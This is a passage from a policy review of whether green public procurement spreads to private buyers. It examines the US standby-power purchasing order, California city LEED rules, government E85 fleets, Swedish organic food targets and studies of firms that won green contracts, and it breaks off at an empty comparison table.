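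Bush signed the order on 31 July 2001. Its one-watt rule could apply to many ordinary products. *Bush tells agencies to buy products that use less standby power* (Daukantas, 2001) mentioned computer monitors, phone chargers, printers and fax machines. But agencies had no way of knowing which models qualified, because manufacturers did not usually publish standby figures and there was no agreed way to measure them.

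FEMP's first definition of standby power covered any device that was "switched off or not performing its primary purpose", but this raised questions about machines with several functions. After discussions with industry, FEMP instead chose the lowest power that a device uses while plugged in. This allowed one simple test for every product, close to a draft international standard. But a machine with a switch that cut the power completely counted as using zero watts, even if nobody used the switch.

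FEMP then narrowed the list of products to cover from 52 types to 20, looking for ordinary commercial products that agencies bought in large numbers, that used more than one watt and that manufacturers could improve cheaply. It left out cordless phones, answering machines and video games because the government bought few of them. That was sensible for saving federal electricity, but the program therefore did not directly address several products common in private homes.

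The third step was a public database. Manufacturers could submit their own standby figures, and anyone could look up products, ranked from lowest to highest power use. FEMP hoped companies would compete for a good place on the list and notice if a rival submitted a false figure.

Finally, FEMP set a purchasing level for each type of product. It first checked whether there was enough variety among products at one watt or less, from at least three suppliers. If not, it tried two watts, and so on. By early 2003 the limit was one watt for laptops, printers, copiers and televisions, two for monitors and three for desktops. In a few cases FEMP set a level before it had shown that enough products were available, and gave manufacturers 6 to 12 months to prepare. It planned to cut the desktop limit to two watts and the monitor limit to one in July 2003.

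### What manufacturers did

The database grew from 80 products from 6 manufacturers at the start of 2002 to nearly 1,500 products from 27 manufacturers a year later. This growth shows that companies cared enough about federal sales to send in their figures, but not that their products improved. A manufacturer could add a model it had been selling for years, and about half the models in the database used more standby power than FEMP recommended.

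Other figures suggest that many products already met FEMP's limits. In December 2002, Energy Star's list contained 2,660 consumer electronics products, such as televisions and video recorders, and about 40 percent of them complied. FEMP usually chose limits that several suppliers could already meet. This made compliance easy for agencies, but it also meant that many purchases under the order required no change from the manufacturer.

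Desktops had more room to improve than laptops. By February 2003, FEMP's database contained only 41 desktop models that met its limit, compared with 302 laptops. Dell promised to design its mainstream desktops to use less than one watt in standby, which was stricter than both the existing limit and the one planned for July. Its vice president for government relations said this was a response to the federal standard and also "benefits Dell's customers throughout the world".

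Dell's promise is the strongest evidence that the order affected private customers. A named company said that a federal requirement had led it to redesign a product for everyone, and the change was larger than the government had asked for. But it is a promise from an executive whose job was to maintain good relations with the government, and Harris and colleagues did not report measurements of the finished computers. They said that other manufacturers, which they did not name, were planning similar changes.

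Manufacturers also had their own reasons to reduce standby power. Doing so typically cost $1 or less per device and often involved replacing an older power supply with a "switch-mode" one. These are smaller and lighter, and one model can work with the different voltages used around the world, so a company that adopts them can ship less weight and stock fewer versions. Some firms would probably have switched for these reasons alone.

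Private customers had done little to encourage the change. Harris and colleagues described one stereo that used more than 20 watts in standby, while an equally good model used 2 watts and cost less. Two washing machines with similar prices and washing efficiency used 5 watts and about half a watt in standby. Such large differences could persist because few shoppers knew about them. A government requirement could plausibly make a difference, but so could a label or a new design that happened to be cheaper.

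### The forecast of 4,000 gigawatt-hours

Harris and colleagues estimated that after five years the order would save the federal government about 230 GWh a year, worth $14 million. They put the national saving at nearly 4,000 GWh, worth about $300 million. The national figure depends mainly on how far they assumed products sold to private buyers would follow.

The calculation began with national sales of each product. The researchers had little hard data on what the government bought, so they assumed it accounted for 5 percent of office equipment sales, 2 percent of large appliance and video equipment sales, and 0.5 percent of other consumer electronics sales. They then estimated how many watts each improved device would save and assumed it would spend 60 percent of the year, or 5,256 hours, in standby.

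A desktop that used 2 watts less would save about 10.5 kilowatt-hours a year. The forecast puts the total saving from federal desktops at 56 gigawatt-hours in the fifth year, which implies that the government would have about 5.3 million improved machines by then. That looks high, because even if every agency complied, the government would have to buy more than a million desktops a year, twice its total purchases of microcomputers in the mid-1990s. Federal purchases may have grown since then, or the assumed 5 percent share may have been too large.

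Harris and colleagues assumed that the share of federal purchases following the rule would rise from 20 to 80 percent over the five years, and that the order's spillover effect on the wider market would rise from 10 to 50 percent. They did not derive either range from observed sales. For desktops alone, the national result implies nearly 64 million improved machines.

The spillover assumption also did not depend on how important the government was as a customer. The national saving is about 12 times the federal saving for desktops, where the government's estimated share of sales is 5 percent, and about 31 times for televisions, where it is 2 percent. These ratios are consistent with the same rate of spillover for both products. But a television maker had less federal business to lose than a computer maker, and so less reason to respond.

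Savings outside government are about 3,760 GWh, or 94 percent of the total. The table below keeps the federal saving the same and scales the rest down in proportion to the spillover. It assumes that product sales, savings per device and the mix of products do not change.

| Assumed spillover, first year to fifth | Saving outside federal government (GWh a year) | National total (GWh a year) |
|---|---|---|
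| 10% to 50%, as in the forecast | 3,761 | 3,994 |
| 5% to 25% | 1,881 | 2,114 |
| 2% to 10% | 752 | 985 |
| None | 0 | 233 |

If spillover was a fifth of the paper's assumption, the national saving would fall by about three quarters but would still be four times the saving in federal offices. The order could therefore have been worthwhile even with modest spillover. But all four rows are consistent with what was known in early 2003, when the paper's data end.

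Even the top row may overstate the order's effect. The forecast does not separately subtract products that would have improved anyway because of cheaper power supplies or policies in other countries. If half of the improved private products would have had low standby power without the order, the spillover would be half as large. The federal figure has the same problem, since an agency may have bought a one-watt laptop for other reasons.

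### Why later improvements do not settle the question

Manufacturers faced pressure from several sources at once to reduce standby power. Japan's government had agreed with industry on a one-watt target for many products by 2003. The European Commission had a voluntary code of conduct, which began with televisions and video recorders and later covered power supplies. Energy Star was also lowering its limits for consumer electronics towards one watt. Many companies that sold to American agencies also sold in these markets, so any of these pressures could have led them to redesign a product.

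Governments later set mandatory limits on standby power. The American energy law of December 2007, which put the one-watt purchasing rule into statute, also limited many external power supplies made from July 2008 to half a watt when no device was drawing power from them. A 2008 European regulation limited most household and office equipment to one watt in standby from January 2010, or two watts if it had an information display, and halved both limits in 2013.

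Standby measurements from after these limits took effect cannot show what Bush's order achieved. A manufacturer that sold a half-watt television in Germany in 2013 was obeying the law, and it might have sold the same design in the United States to avoid making two versions. Measurements from 2002 to 2007 are more useful. If federal purchasing had a distinct effect, standby power in those years should have fallen further in desktops and printers, which FEMP covered, than in cordless phones and answering machines, which it did not. The difference should also have been greater in the United States than in countries without such a purchasing rule.

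## Did green rules for city buildings spread to private developers?

The 1993 computer order covered the whole federal government at once, so researchers had no similar market without such an order for comparison. Green building rules are easier to study because cities adopted them at different times, and many never did. Simcoe and Toffel used these differences to test whether private developers build more green buildings when a city requires only its own buildings to be green. They found that developers did, but the evidence that the rules caused the increase is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

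### Cities that bound only themselves

LEED began in 1998. A building earns points for design features and environmental performance, and the total decides whether its certificate is basic, silver, gold or platinum. Some points are cheap to earn, such as those for bike racks, while others are expensive, such as those for cleaning up contaminated land. A developer registers a project with the Green Building Council at the start to declare that it intends to certify the building, and receives a plaque once the building is finished and the council has approved it.

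By 2008, 155 American cities had a green building policy, and 40 of them were in California, more than in any other state. Simcoe and Toffel collected data on 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008 and looked up the text of each policy. Of the policies they found, 87 percent included a rule for new public buildings, and nine in ten of those rules named LEED. Irvine, for example, decided in 2005 to require LEED certification for its new public buildings of more than 5,000 square feet.

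Seven of the California cities also imposed green requirements on private construction. Simcoe and Toffel left those seven cities out of the group of adopting cities because developers there were obeying a law. They ended their analysis in 2008 because regulation of private building was increasing, and a statewide green building policy took effect in August 2009.

A developer could have good reasons to build green without any rule. Several studies that Simcoe and Toffel cite found that LEED buildings had 3 to 5 percent higher rents, fewer vacancies and higher sale prices. Registering and certifying a project cost less than $3,000 in fees, and the extra design work and paperwork came to about $30,000 for a typical project of 50,000 square feet. If such a building rented for, say, $20 per square foot a year, a 3 percent premium would bring in $30,000 in the first year, enough to cover the design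 work and paperwork. The developer would still have to pay for any more expensive materials and equipment. Tenants may also have been paying partly for other features, since developers who seek certification may build nicer buildings in other ways too.

In the seller's-choice calculation, private customers were willing to pay extra for the feature, so private green building would probably have grown in California even without city rules. Simcoe and Toffel therefore had to find out whether it grew faster in cities that had a rule.

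### Finding comparable cities

Excluding the four largest, the cities that adopted rules had an average population of about 144,000, compared with 25,000 for the state's other cities. Their residents were also richer, better educated and more likely to drive a Prius. Developers there would probably have built more green buildings even without the rules.

Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared cities only with others of similar size and similar taste for green products. They sorted the cities into ten population bands and split each band by the share of cars that were Priuses. They kept only the groups that contained both cities with a rule and cities without one. Within each group, they weighted the cities without a rule so that together they counted as much as the cities with one. In a group with two adopting cities and ten others, each of the ten counted as a fifth of a city.

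This left 26 adopting cities and 180 comparison cities. Los Angeles, San Diego, San Jose and San Francisco dropped out because no city without a rule was large enough to compare with them, and Oakland, Berkeley and Ventura had no close match either. The main results therefore come from places such as Anaheim, Irvine and Santa Monica.

The matching worked well on most of what Simcoe and Toffel could measure. Although they matched the cities only on population and Prius ownership, the two groups no longer differed significantly in income, education, solar installations or votes on environmental ballot measures. But the adopting cities averaged 140 new non-residential building starts between 2003 and 2007, compared with 110 in the comparison cities. That difference was not statistically significant, but a test on 26 cities can easily miss a real difference. Simcoe and Toffel adjusted for construction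 when they estimated the effect of the rules.

They also compared 80 cities that had no rule but bordered a city with one to 291 similar cities. A city that adopts a green rule for its own buildings might also give private green projects faster permits, which would increase private green building even if the city's purchasing had no effect. But the city doesn't issue permits in neighbouring cities, so favourable treatment could not easily explain growth there.

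### More private green buildings, in the cities and next door

The rules led adopting cities to register 0.56 more municipal LEED buildings for each year since adoption than comparison cities did. Private developers in the adopting cities registered 2.1 more a year, or nearly four for every extra municipal building. The 95 percent range for the private yearly figure is wide, at roughly 0.8 to 3.5.

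Simcoe and Toffel also counted the architects, contractors and other building professionals who passed the LEED exam. The table shows both outcomes, and its percentages give each yearly gain as a share of the average city's total for 2001 to 2008.

| Extra per year since adoption | Adopting cities | Neighbouring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Private LEED registrations | 2.1 (about 30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Newly accredited professionals | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

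The figure of 9.2 professionals is significant only at the 10 percent level, while the other three figures meet the stricter 5 percent standard that researchers usually apply.

The 30 percent figure comes from dividing the 2.1 registrations that a city with a rule gained each year by the 7.4 that an average city registered over the whole eight years. It does not mean that yearly registrations rose by 30 percent. Simcoe and Toffel's summary statistics imply that by 2008 the adopting cities had had their rules for about three years on average. A city with a rule for that long would have gained six or seven private green buildings.

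This also explains why an earlier version of the study seems to report a bigger effect. Simcoe and Toffel (2012), in *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, compared cities with and without a rule, regardless of how long each rule had been in place. They found 7.5 more private registrations in the adopting cities, an increase of 90 percent. NBER's summary, *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013), reported that LEED had spread "nearly twice as fast" in those cities. The 90 percent is the whole gain since adoption and the 30 percent is the gain per year, so the two versions roughly agree on how many private buildings the rules added.

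### Did the rules cause the growth?

These figures compare different cities in 2008. A city might differ from its matches in ways not reflected in Prius ownership, such as having an active local association of architects. Simcoe and Toffel therefore also checked whether registrations in each city sped up after adoption more than in the comparison cities over the same years.

The best estimate for the adopting cities was 1.1 extra private registrations in the first year of a rule, twice that in the second and three times that in the third. This adds up to nearly seven buildings over three years, about the same as in the 2008 comparison. But neither this estimate nor the one for accredited professionals is statistically significant, so the before-and-after data are compatible with both a large effect and no effect.

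In the neighbouring cities, both estimates were significant but much smaller. The extra registrations add up to less than one private green building per city over five years.

The results for adopting cities also depend on whether Simcoe and Toffel weighted the comparison cities. Without the weights, the estimates were larger and became statistically significant. That is only mildly reassuring, because the weights were meant to make the two groups comparable.

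The timing raises another doubt, because professionals in neighbouring cities were already gaining accreditation unusually fast before the rule next door took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate before a council's vote may have alerted local architects. That is plausible, but architects and councils might both have been responding to growing regional interest in green building. In the 2012 version, the early rise appeared in the adopting cities instead of their neighbours, so its location depends on the method. Private registrations, the more important outcome, showed no significant early rise in either version.

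Some councils may also have adopted a green building rule because the practice was already catching on locally. Brandtner (2022), in *Green American City*, concluded that nonprofit organisations were among the early adopters of green construction, and that municipal policies came later and gave the practice more legitimacy. Simcoe and Toffel tested for such an effect and found that neither LEED registrations nor accredited professionals predicted which cities would adopt a rule. Both findings could be right, because a few admired buildings might persuade a council without making the city's total unusually high.

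The evidence from neighbouring cities makes it less likely that permits or other local favours explain the results. But many of these neighbours may be suburbs of big cities, because Los Angeles, San Francisco and the other two largest cities count as adopters in this part of the study. Simcoe and Toffel matched the neighbours on population, income and environmental attitudes, but not on closeness to a big city. A suburb of San Francisco could attract more companies that want a green office than a city elsewhere with similar income and environmental attitudes.

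Developers may also have expected green requirements to be extended to them. Seven California cities had already applied such requirements to private buildings, and the state followed in 2009. A developer who expects such a law has a reason to learn how to build green before it arrives. Simcoe and Toffel list anticipated regulation as a possible explanation. The growth in neighbouring cities does not fully rule it out, because developers there could expect their own council to copy the rule. To the extent that this happened, the purchasing rule worked as a warning of regulation and would have less effect where regulation was unlikely.

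### Why developers might have followed

By 2008, the average adopting city had registered only about two more municipal green buildings than it would have without the rule. That is a small number to have led to six or seven private ones. Two buildings are unlikely to have made green materials much cheaper through scale alone, and Simcoe and Toffel's tests also provide evidence against that explanation.

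If lower costs or stronger competition explained the growth, the rules should have had their largest effect in small markets. Simcoe and Toffel compared the effect on accredited professionals across markets of different sizes. In five of six comparisons, size made no significant difference. In the sixth, the rules had a larger effect where there was more construction, the opposite of the pattern expected from lower costs. The evidence is indirect because the tests used market size, not the prices that architects and suppliers charged.

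Simcoe and Toffel also found little sign that publicity or the city's moral example explained the growth. Either should have had the most influence in environmentally minded cities, but the effect was no larger in cities with more college graduates or more support for environmental ballot measures. The result for Prius ownership is less clear. The main test found no significant difference, but when they measured green building registrations relative to the number of new buildings, the effect was larger in adopting cities with many Priuses. Publicity could therefore have played some part.

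Simcoe and Toffel favoured the explanation that developers and architects had been waiting for each other, which requires effects in both directions. Green buildings and accredited professionals increase together, so a correlation cannot show which causes which. To separate the two effects, they used instrumental variables, a method that involves finding something that changes one without directly affecting the other.

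To estimate how accredited professionals affect private developers in a city, Simcoe and Toffel used green rules in other cities 25 to 50 miles away. When a city adopts a rule for its own buildings, architects across the region have a reason to take the LEED exam, but a private developer 40 miles away has no reason to care about the rule. If more green buildings then appear in the developer's town, the newly trained architects are the likely cause. They applied this method to 244 cities that had more than 20,000 residents and no rule of their own. Their estimate implies that doubling the number of accredited professionals within 25 miles led to about 0.4 more private registrations per city by 2008.

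To estimate how developers affected professionals, the researchers used the amount of new construction in each city, adjusting for population. More construction makes it more likely that at least one building will be green and that local professionals will want the qualification. By this estimate, each private registration led about three more people in the city to become accredited.

Both effects were positive and significant, as the deadlock explanation requires, but both estimates rest on assumptions that may not hold. A building boom might lead architects to take the exam because there is more work to compete for, whether or not any local project is green. The assumption about distant rules may fail because some architects from a city with a rule probably worked on projects 40 miles away themselves. Half of all building sites were more than 28 miles from the office of their architect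 or general contractor. Expertise would still be spreading, but the estimate would attribute the work of distant architects to nearby ones. The estimated effect of doubling the number of professionals also fell when Simcoe and Toffel included small towns, to less than 0.1 registrations per city, and was significant only at the 10 percent level.

Research on demonstration projects gives some independent support to the idea that local experience matters. *Do Pilot and Demonstration Projects Work?* (Blackburn, Flowers and colleagues, 2020) found that the local rate of green building adoption doubled after someone completed a pilot or demonstration project. It attributed this to learning within the local market and among building owners who knew one another. But an earlier version of the paper, from 2018, put the increase at only 12 percent, so the direction of the effect seems better established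 than its size.

### Registered buildings and finished ones

Registration shows only that a developer intends to seek a certificate. Simcoe and Toffel used it because certification usually came two to three years later, so counting certified buildings would have missed many projects begun near the end of their study. They relied on anecdotal evidence that few registered projects failed to earn a certificate.

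*The effect of municipal policy on U.S. green building activity* (Cidell and Cope, 2013) covers every American city with more than 50,000 people. Cities with a green building policy had more buildings registered for LEED certification, but the study found no significant relationship with the number actually certified. Cidell and Cope still considered this very strong evidence that the policies led to more green buildings. The delay between registration and certification could explain the gap, since many projects in a fast-growing programme will be unfinished at any given time. But some developers may also have registered while LEED was fashionable and then lost interest. Checking the same projects several years later would show which explanation is right.

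Some of the growth could also have come from developers who were already building to a similar standard, either without a certificate or with Energy Star's label for buildings, and switched to LEED once the city named it. Simcoe and Toffel thought developers would seek LEED certification anyway for most buildings that qualified, because it cost little and seemed to bring higher rents. That is reasonable for the years when LEED was well known, but less so for the early years, when the label would have meant little to tenants.

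Simcoe and Toffel also did not measure whether the additional buildings saved energy. LEED certification depends more on design features than on actual energy use. One study they cite estimated that certified buildings used 25 to 30 percent less energy than the national average for comparable projects. That study covered 121 projects whose owners had volunteered their data, and owners of buildings that performed poorly had less reason to volunteer.

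### Where the result might not apply

Simcoe and Toffel warn against extending their findings to markets where the government buys only a small share, where private buyers gain little directly, or where standards and technologies are already mature. California's building market seemed favourable on all three counts. Governments were large customers for construction, green buildings earned higher rents, and LEED was just becoming the dominant standard.

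The government's share may have mattered less than the other two conditions. The 26 percent figure that Simcoe and Toffel cite is for maintenance and repair by every level of government, whereas the rules they studied mostly covered new buildings for a single city. In their matched sample, there was about one municipal LEED registration for every eight private ones. If the rules caused the private growth, they did so even though the city was not a dominant customer for green buildings.

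A supply of trained architects makes it easier for a developer to build green, but the developer still needs a private benefit from doing so. In California, that benefit was higher rents. The study gives no evidence that a city's rule would also have spread a feature that cost developers money and that tenants did not value.

Later national evidence points the same way but is less specific. *Federal policy, local policy, and green building certifications in the U.S* (2020) examined LEED retrofits of commercial buildings and linked the introduction of a local requirement to an extra 0.22 square feet of certified space per resident, compared with an average of 0.6 square feet in 2016. Federal policies and changes to LEED itself were also associated with more certifications, but the researchers found those two influences difficult to separate.

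No one appears to have repeated the California comparison. A research index lists dozens of later works that cite Simcoe and Toffel, and none is titled as a replication. The 2009 policy would make it difficult to extend the study to later years in California. Elsewhere, green practices have moved into building codes that cities and states can enforce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Green Building Overview and Issues*. Once a code applies to private developers, a researcher can no longer tell whether they are following the city's example or obeying the law.

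## What do studies of other products and other countries find?

Simcoe and Toffel concluded that California's cities had helped developers and architects who were waiting for each other. Drivers and filling stations can get stuck the same way. Few people want a car that needs an unusual fuel if no local station sells it, and few stations will install a pump if nobody nearby can use it. American governments tried to solve this for ethanol by buying the cars first.

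### Government cars and ethanol pumps

E85 is a motor fuel of about 85 percent ethanol and 15 percent gasoline. Only flex-fuel vehicles can burn it, but they can also run on ordinary gasoline. Federal and state rules required many government fleets to buy flex-fuel or other alternative-fuel vehicles, partly to cut the fleets' gasoline use and partly so that stations would start selling the fuel to everyone.

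Corts (2010), in *Building out alternative fuel retail infrastructure*, tested whether government purchases of flex-fuel vehicles led more filling stations to sell E85. He compared 567 counties in six Midwestern states, which together had more than 60 percent of the country's E85 stations at the end of 2007. After adjusting for population, income, politics, farm employment, gasoline prices and the number of filling stations, he found that a county had, on average, one more station selling E85 for every 100 to 170 government flex-fuel vehicles.

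E85 stations may instead have led governments to buy flex-fuel vehicles, because a fleet manager has more reason to buy them where E85 is already on sale. Corts therefore used the size of each county's whole government fleet, which depends much less on whether local stations sell ethanol, and still found the effect. This method works only if a large government fleet has no other connection to E85. But a county with many state offices could have both a large fleet and officials who promote ethanol in other ways.

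Shriver (2010), in *Network Effects in Alternative Fuel Adoption*, followed about 7,000 zip codes in six states from 2001 to 2006 and found that fleets mattered much less. He estimated that a station with no local competitor needed at least 204 privately owned flex-fuel vehicles nearby to make money from E85, and that replacing one private vehicle took about seven fleet vehicles. A station relying only on fleets would therefore need more than 1,400 vehicles, roughly ten times Corts's figure.

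The two numbers measure slightly different things. Corts estimated an average difference between counties, while Shriver estimated a break-even point and included rental cars and taxis in his fleets. Shriver thought the difference came from the data, since Corts had a single snapshot and Shriver had six years. Both found that more flex-fuel vehicles led to more stations, but their estimates are too far apart for anyone to say with confidence how many government cars it takes to add a station.

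The policy also assumed that private drivers would buy flex-fuel cars once they could find the fuel. Corts could not test this, and wrote in the magazine Resources that the available data provided little evidence about it. Shriver tested it and estimated that one more E85 station in a typical market raised private purchases of flex-fuel vehicles by 12 percent a year. This does not show whether the buyers filled those cars with ethanol.

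### Did private drivers adopt the fuel?

E85 did not become a private norm, since most drivers were not filling up with it. Shriver quotes Rick Wagoner, then chairman of General Motors, as saying that the vast majority of ethanol-capable vehicles did not use ethanol because people didn't know where to buy it. In September 2007, fewer than 1,200 of the country's 135,000 filling stations sold E85. Corts puts the number at over 2,300 by the end of 2010, which would still be less than 2 percent of all stations.

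Flex-fuel cars became common mainly because a 1988 law gave car makers generous credits towards the federal fuel-economy standards for building vehicles that could run on alternative fuels. Making a gasoline model compatible with E85 cost only $50 to $100, so this was a cheap way to comply. Manufacturers offered flex-fuel versions of their best-selling pickups, sedans and vans, typically at no extra charge. A customer could easily buy one without wanting ethanol, or without noticing that the car could use it. Sales of these vehicles are therefore a poor measure of interest in the fuel, and the government's purchases did little to increase them.

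Drivers also had a good reason to keep buying gasoline. A flex-fuel vehicle travels 25 to 30 percent fewer miles on a gallon of E85 than on a gallon of gasoline, so the driver loses money unless E85 is cheaper by about the same percentage. Corts saw the cars' ability to run on either fuel as an advantage for the policy, because governments could buy and use them before any E85 pumps existed, but it also allowed every owner to keep using only gasoline.

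Even federal drivers mostly ignored E85, although they did not pay for their own fuel and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 required agencies to run flexible-fuel vehicles on alternative fuel whenever they had access to it. *Refueling Behavior of Flexible Fuel Vehicle Drivers in the Federal Fleet* (Daley, Nangle et al., 2014) matched fuel purchases at 12 agencies with a map of E85 stations. It counted a missed opportunity whenever a driver bought gasoline with E85 on sale at the same station or within five miles. In the 2012 fiscal year, drivers chose E85 only 24 percent of the time when it was available, with agencies ranging from 6 to 39 percent.

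Daley and colleagues also surveyed the drivers and found that those who knew about the legal requirement said they were more willing to go out of their way for E85, so ignorance of the requirement was probably part of the problem. If drivers had used E85 at every opportunity, federal consumption of it would have risen from the equivalent of about 12 million gallons of gasoline to 57 million.

The low rate of use may help explain why Shriver found that a fleet vehicle did so little to support a station. It also makes Corts's result somewhat puzzling, since 100 government cars that rarely run on ethanol create little demand for it. Station owners may have installed pumps because they expected more demand than they got.

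### Organic food in Sweden

Sweden's 25 percent target for organic food in public purchasing was also meant to change how the country farmed. It did not legally bind municipalities, but many adopted it or set a higher one. By 2019 about 39 percent of publicly purchased food was organic, according to Jörgensen, compared with 7.4 percent of food sold in shops.

Tunberg (2021), in *The public sector can contribute to increased organic food production*, summarises the economist Hanna Lindström's doctoral thesis on the results. Using data on purchases from 2003 to 2016, Lindström found that the national goal had raised the organic share of what municipalities bought, which was the first thing it had to do.

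In *How Green Public Procurement can drive conversion of farmland*, Lindström, Lundberg and Marklund (2020) combined the purchasing data with figures on farmland and subsidies, and found that these purchases increased the area of organic farmland in Sweden. Jörgensen quotes their estimate as an elasticity of 0.40, which means that 10 percent more organic purchasing leads to about 4 percent more organic farmland.

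Subsidies to organic farmers also had a significant effect, which is difficult to separate from that of public purchasing. An analysis of the same policy and years, presented at a 2018 conference, attributed the growth in organic land to subsidies and found that public purchasing could not explain it. The published result deserves more weight, but it is not very secure because it can disappear under a different method.

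Jörgensen used national totals instead. He estimated that every extra million kronor that public and private buyers in Sweden spent on organic food added 12 hectares of organic farmland two years later. The estimate was 34 hectares when he counted only foods that Swedish farms produce in large amounts, such as meat, milk and grain. But he had only 14 yearly observations, and public and private purchases rose almost perfectly together. He found only weak evidence that public purchases had a larger effect than private ones.

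Much of the extra money did not reach Swedish farms. In 2018, customers paid about 5.3 billion kronor more for organic food than they would have paid for ordinary food. Swedish farmers received 1.1 billion, about 20 percent. Most of the rest went to foreign producers, processors and shops. Bananas were the best-selling organic product, and a school that buys them does not add organic farmland in Sweden. Jörgensen estimated that adding one hectare of organic land through public purchasing cost taxpayers 7,000 to 20,000 kronor, depending on which foods public buyers chose. He thought it would make more sense to set high organic targets for a few foods than for food in general.

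Households bought much more organic food too. Total organic sales, adjusted for inflation, were about six times as high in 2019 as in 2004. Public bodies accounted for only 8 to 18 percent of these sales in any year, so most of the growth must have come from private customers. But no one has measured how much households would have bought without the public purchases or the advertising that ran alongside them.

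Prices are a little more informative. Across five common products, the extra cost of organic food fell by about a third between the early 2010s and 2018, as the government had expected from economies of scale. However, two of the five products were bananas and coffee, and demand from Swedish school kitchens probably didn't make organic farming in the tropics much cheaper.

Any benefit to households may also have been small, because public kitchens and households want different package sizes. Jörgensen had earlier found that this difference limits the savings producers can pass on to shops. It is a mild form of split product line, even though the food is the same.

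Jörgensen suggested that public purchases may have crowded out private ones for a time, but did not measure this. A farm needs about two years to convert to organic methods, so supply cannot respond quickly. Between 2013 and 2016, organic consumption more than doubled while organic farmland grew by only 2.7 percent, and the farmers' association reported considerable shortages. The risk of crowding out was probably greatest for milk, because the dairy company Arla sold as much as a third of its organic output to public bodies. Tunberg reports Lindström's finding that private buyers of organic milk are relatively sensitive to even small price differences, so some would probably have switched to ordinary milk if public demand had raised the price.

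Organic products made up 8.9 percent of the Swedish food market in 2021, according to the *Sweden Organic Sector Factsheet*. That share is high by international standards, but after 15 years of public targets, organic food was still far from the norm for Swedish households.

### What happened to the firms that bid for green contracts

Several other studies look at individual suppliers instead of whole markets. They can show whether a contract changes the firm that wins it, but usually not whether a norm has spread. The winner might improve only what it sells to the government, or its rivals might not change.

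Green criteria may not change which firm wins a contract. If only firms that are already green bid, the government pays them for what they were doing anyway. Lundberg, Marklund, Strömbäck and Sundström (2015) studied who bids on Swedish contracts for cleaning services, where green criteria can cover, for example, the chemicals that cleaners use or the vehicles they drive. According to Krieger and Zipperer (2022), in *Does green public procurement trigger environmental innovations?*, the study found no consistent pattern in how the criteria affected which firms took part. So the criteria did not reliably attract greener suppliers or keep others away. This is discouraging if the purpose was to influence the whole industry, though a firm could still have changed its methods after winning.

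Krieger and Zipperer studied whether winning a green contract led German firms to introduce greener products. They matched a national innovation survey of 6,373 firms with a European database of public contracts from 2006 to 2015. They counted a contract as green if the government considered environmental factors, such as emissions or energy use, when choosing the winner.

Firms that had won a green contract in the previous three years were 20 percentage points more likely to have introduced a more environmentally friendly product. This is a large effect, since only 35 percent of all survey responses reported such a product. But only 94 firms in the sample ever won a green contract, and only about 36 survey responses came from firms that had won one in the previous three years. The margin of error is therefore wide, with a 95 percent range of roughly 2 to 38 points.

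The survey also relied on firms' own accounts of their products and accepted small environmental improvements as well as large ones. A product counted as an innovation if it was new to the firm, even if competitors already sold something similar. This definition is reasonable for a study of how green products spread, but it can include products that involved no invention.

The firms might also have introduced the products first and won the contracts because of them. Krieger and Zipperer checked for this and found that firms that won green contracts after 2008 had been no more innovative than others in 2008. This makes it more believable that the contracts led to the innovation. However, an earlier version of the research, *Green Public Procurement and the Innovation Activities of Firms* (Zipperer 2019), found no conclusive effect on environmental innovation.

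Small and medium-sized firms became 25 percentage points more likely to introduce a greener product, but Krieger and Zipperer found no significant effect on larger firms. They also found no significant effect on how firms of any size made their products. They suggested that smaller firms responded more because each contract mattered more to them, which fits the seller's-choice calculation. The results do not show whether the firms sold the new products to private customers.

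Krieger and Zipperer mention one contract that did lead to further sales. In 2010 the Norwegian government held a competition to supply a car ferry, and gave 40 percent of the marks for low energy use, low emissions and innovation. The winning shipbuilder, Fjellstrand, produced the world's first large all-electric ferry, and by 2018 had received 53 more orders for ferries of the same type. Other public authorities may have placed some of these orders, since governments pay for many ferry routes. The tender also required the ferry to be at least 15 to 20 percent more efficient than existing diesel ones, which made it much more ambitious than an order for products already on the market.

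A newer German study gives a reason to be cautious about purchasing rules that rely on existing labels, as the American computer orders did. In *The Effects of Public Procurement Requirements and Voluntary Standards*, Krieger and Rainville (2025) used survey data on 5,127 firms and found that purchasing requirements encouraged innovations with large environmental benefits, but that combining the requirements with voluntary standards offset this effect. They think this is probably because governments often use a standard as a fixed threshold, which has the usual weakness of a pass-or-fail rule.

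China's government publishes a list of green products for public purchasing. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How government green procurement incentivises corporate green innovation?*, compared the change in contractors' green innovation with the change at other firms. They found that the list improved the amount and quality of contractors' innovation, partly by making it easier for them to finance their work. Short-sighted managers and local governments focused on economic growth weakened the effect. The benefits also reached other firms in the supply chain, but a supplier may have changed only because its customer had a government contract to fulfil.

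The American study of recycled materials by Chiappinelli and colleagues comes closest to measuring private purchases, because it tracked contract winners' revenue from other customers. It covered 1,023 firms, 356 of which won a green contract. The 2025 version still found no evidence of crowding out.

Two details weaken this as evidence of spillover. The firms that won contracts were already much larger than the others, and the researchers say they therefore cannot treat the later growth in total revenue as an effect of the contracts. The contracts were also tiny compared with the firms. The average winner received about $13 million a year from green contracts, or about 0.04 percent of its $31 billion in total revenue. It is hard to see why orders that small would lead a firm to cut its emissions by 5 percent relative to its assets, as the study found. The effect was stronger at firms that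 depended more on green contracts, which supports the researchers' explanation, but some other change at the winning firms could also have contributed.

Studies also disagree about which firms win. Chiappinelli and colleagues found that winners and other firms had similar emissions relative to their assets before the first contract. A global study described in Rotman Insights Hub's *Green contracts may reward dirty firms* found that firms with higher emissions were more likely to win green contracts, and that their emissions then fell. If this is right, green contracts at least reach firms with room to improve. But the finding that emissions fell still covers only the winners, and the market could stay just as polluting if customers who wanted the cheaper, dirtier product bought it from other firms.

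Orsatti and colleagues (2020), cited by Krieger and Zipperer, studied a wider group of firms. They compared American commuting zones (areas where people live and work) and found that 1 percent more spending on green purchasing was associated with about 0.05 percent more green patents. Some of those patents could belong to firms with no government contract, so the result might reflect some spillover between firms. However, places with many inventive companies may also win more green contracts, and patents are weak evidence of what private customers buy.

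### Effects on suppliers and effects on markets

The table separates studies of whole markets from studies of suppliers, and includes the California building study for comparison. The government's share of demand does not by itself explain the results. The share of organic food bought by Swedish public bodies was similar to the share of green buildings bought by California cities, but researchers linked public purchases to private ones only in California. Private incentives also differed, since property developers could expect higher rents from a green building, while drivers who chose E85 got fewer miles to the gallon.

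| Product and study | Effect on | Public share of demand | Outcome measured | Effect | Did private purchases change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
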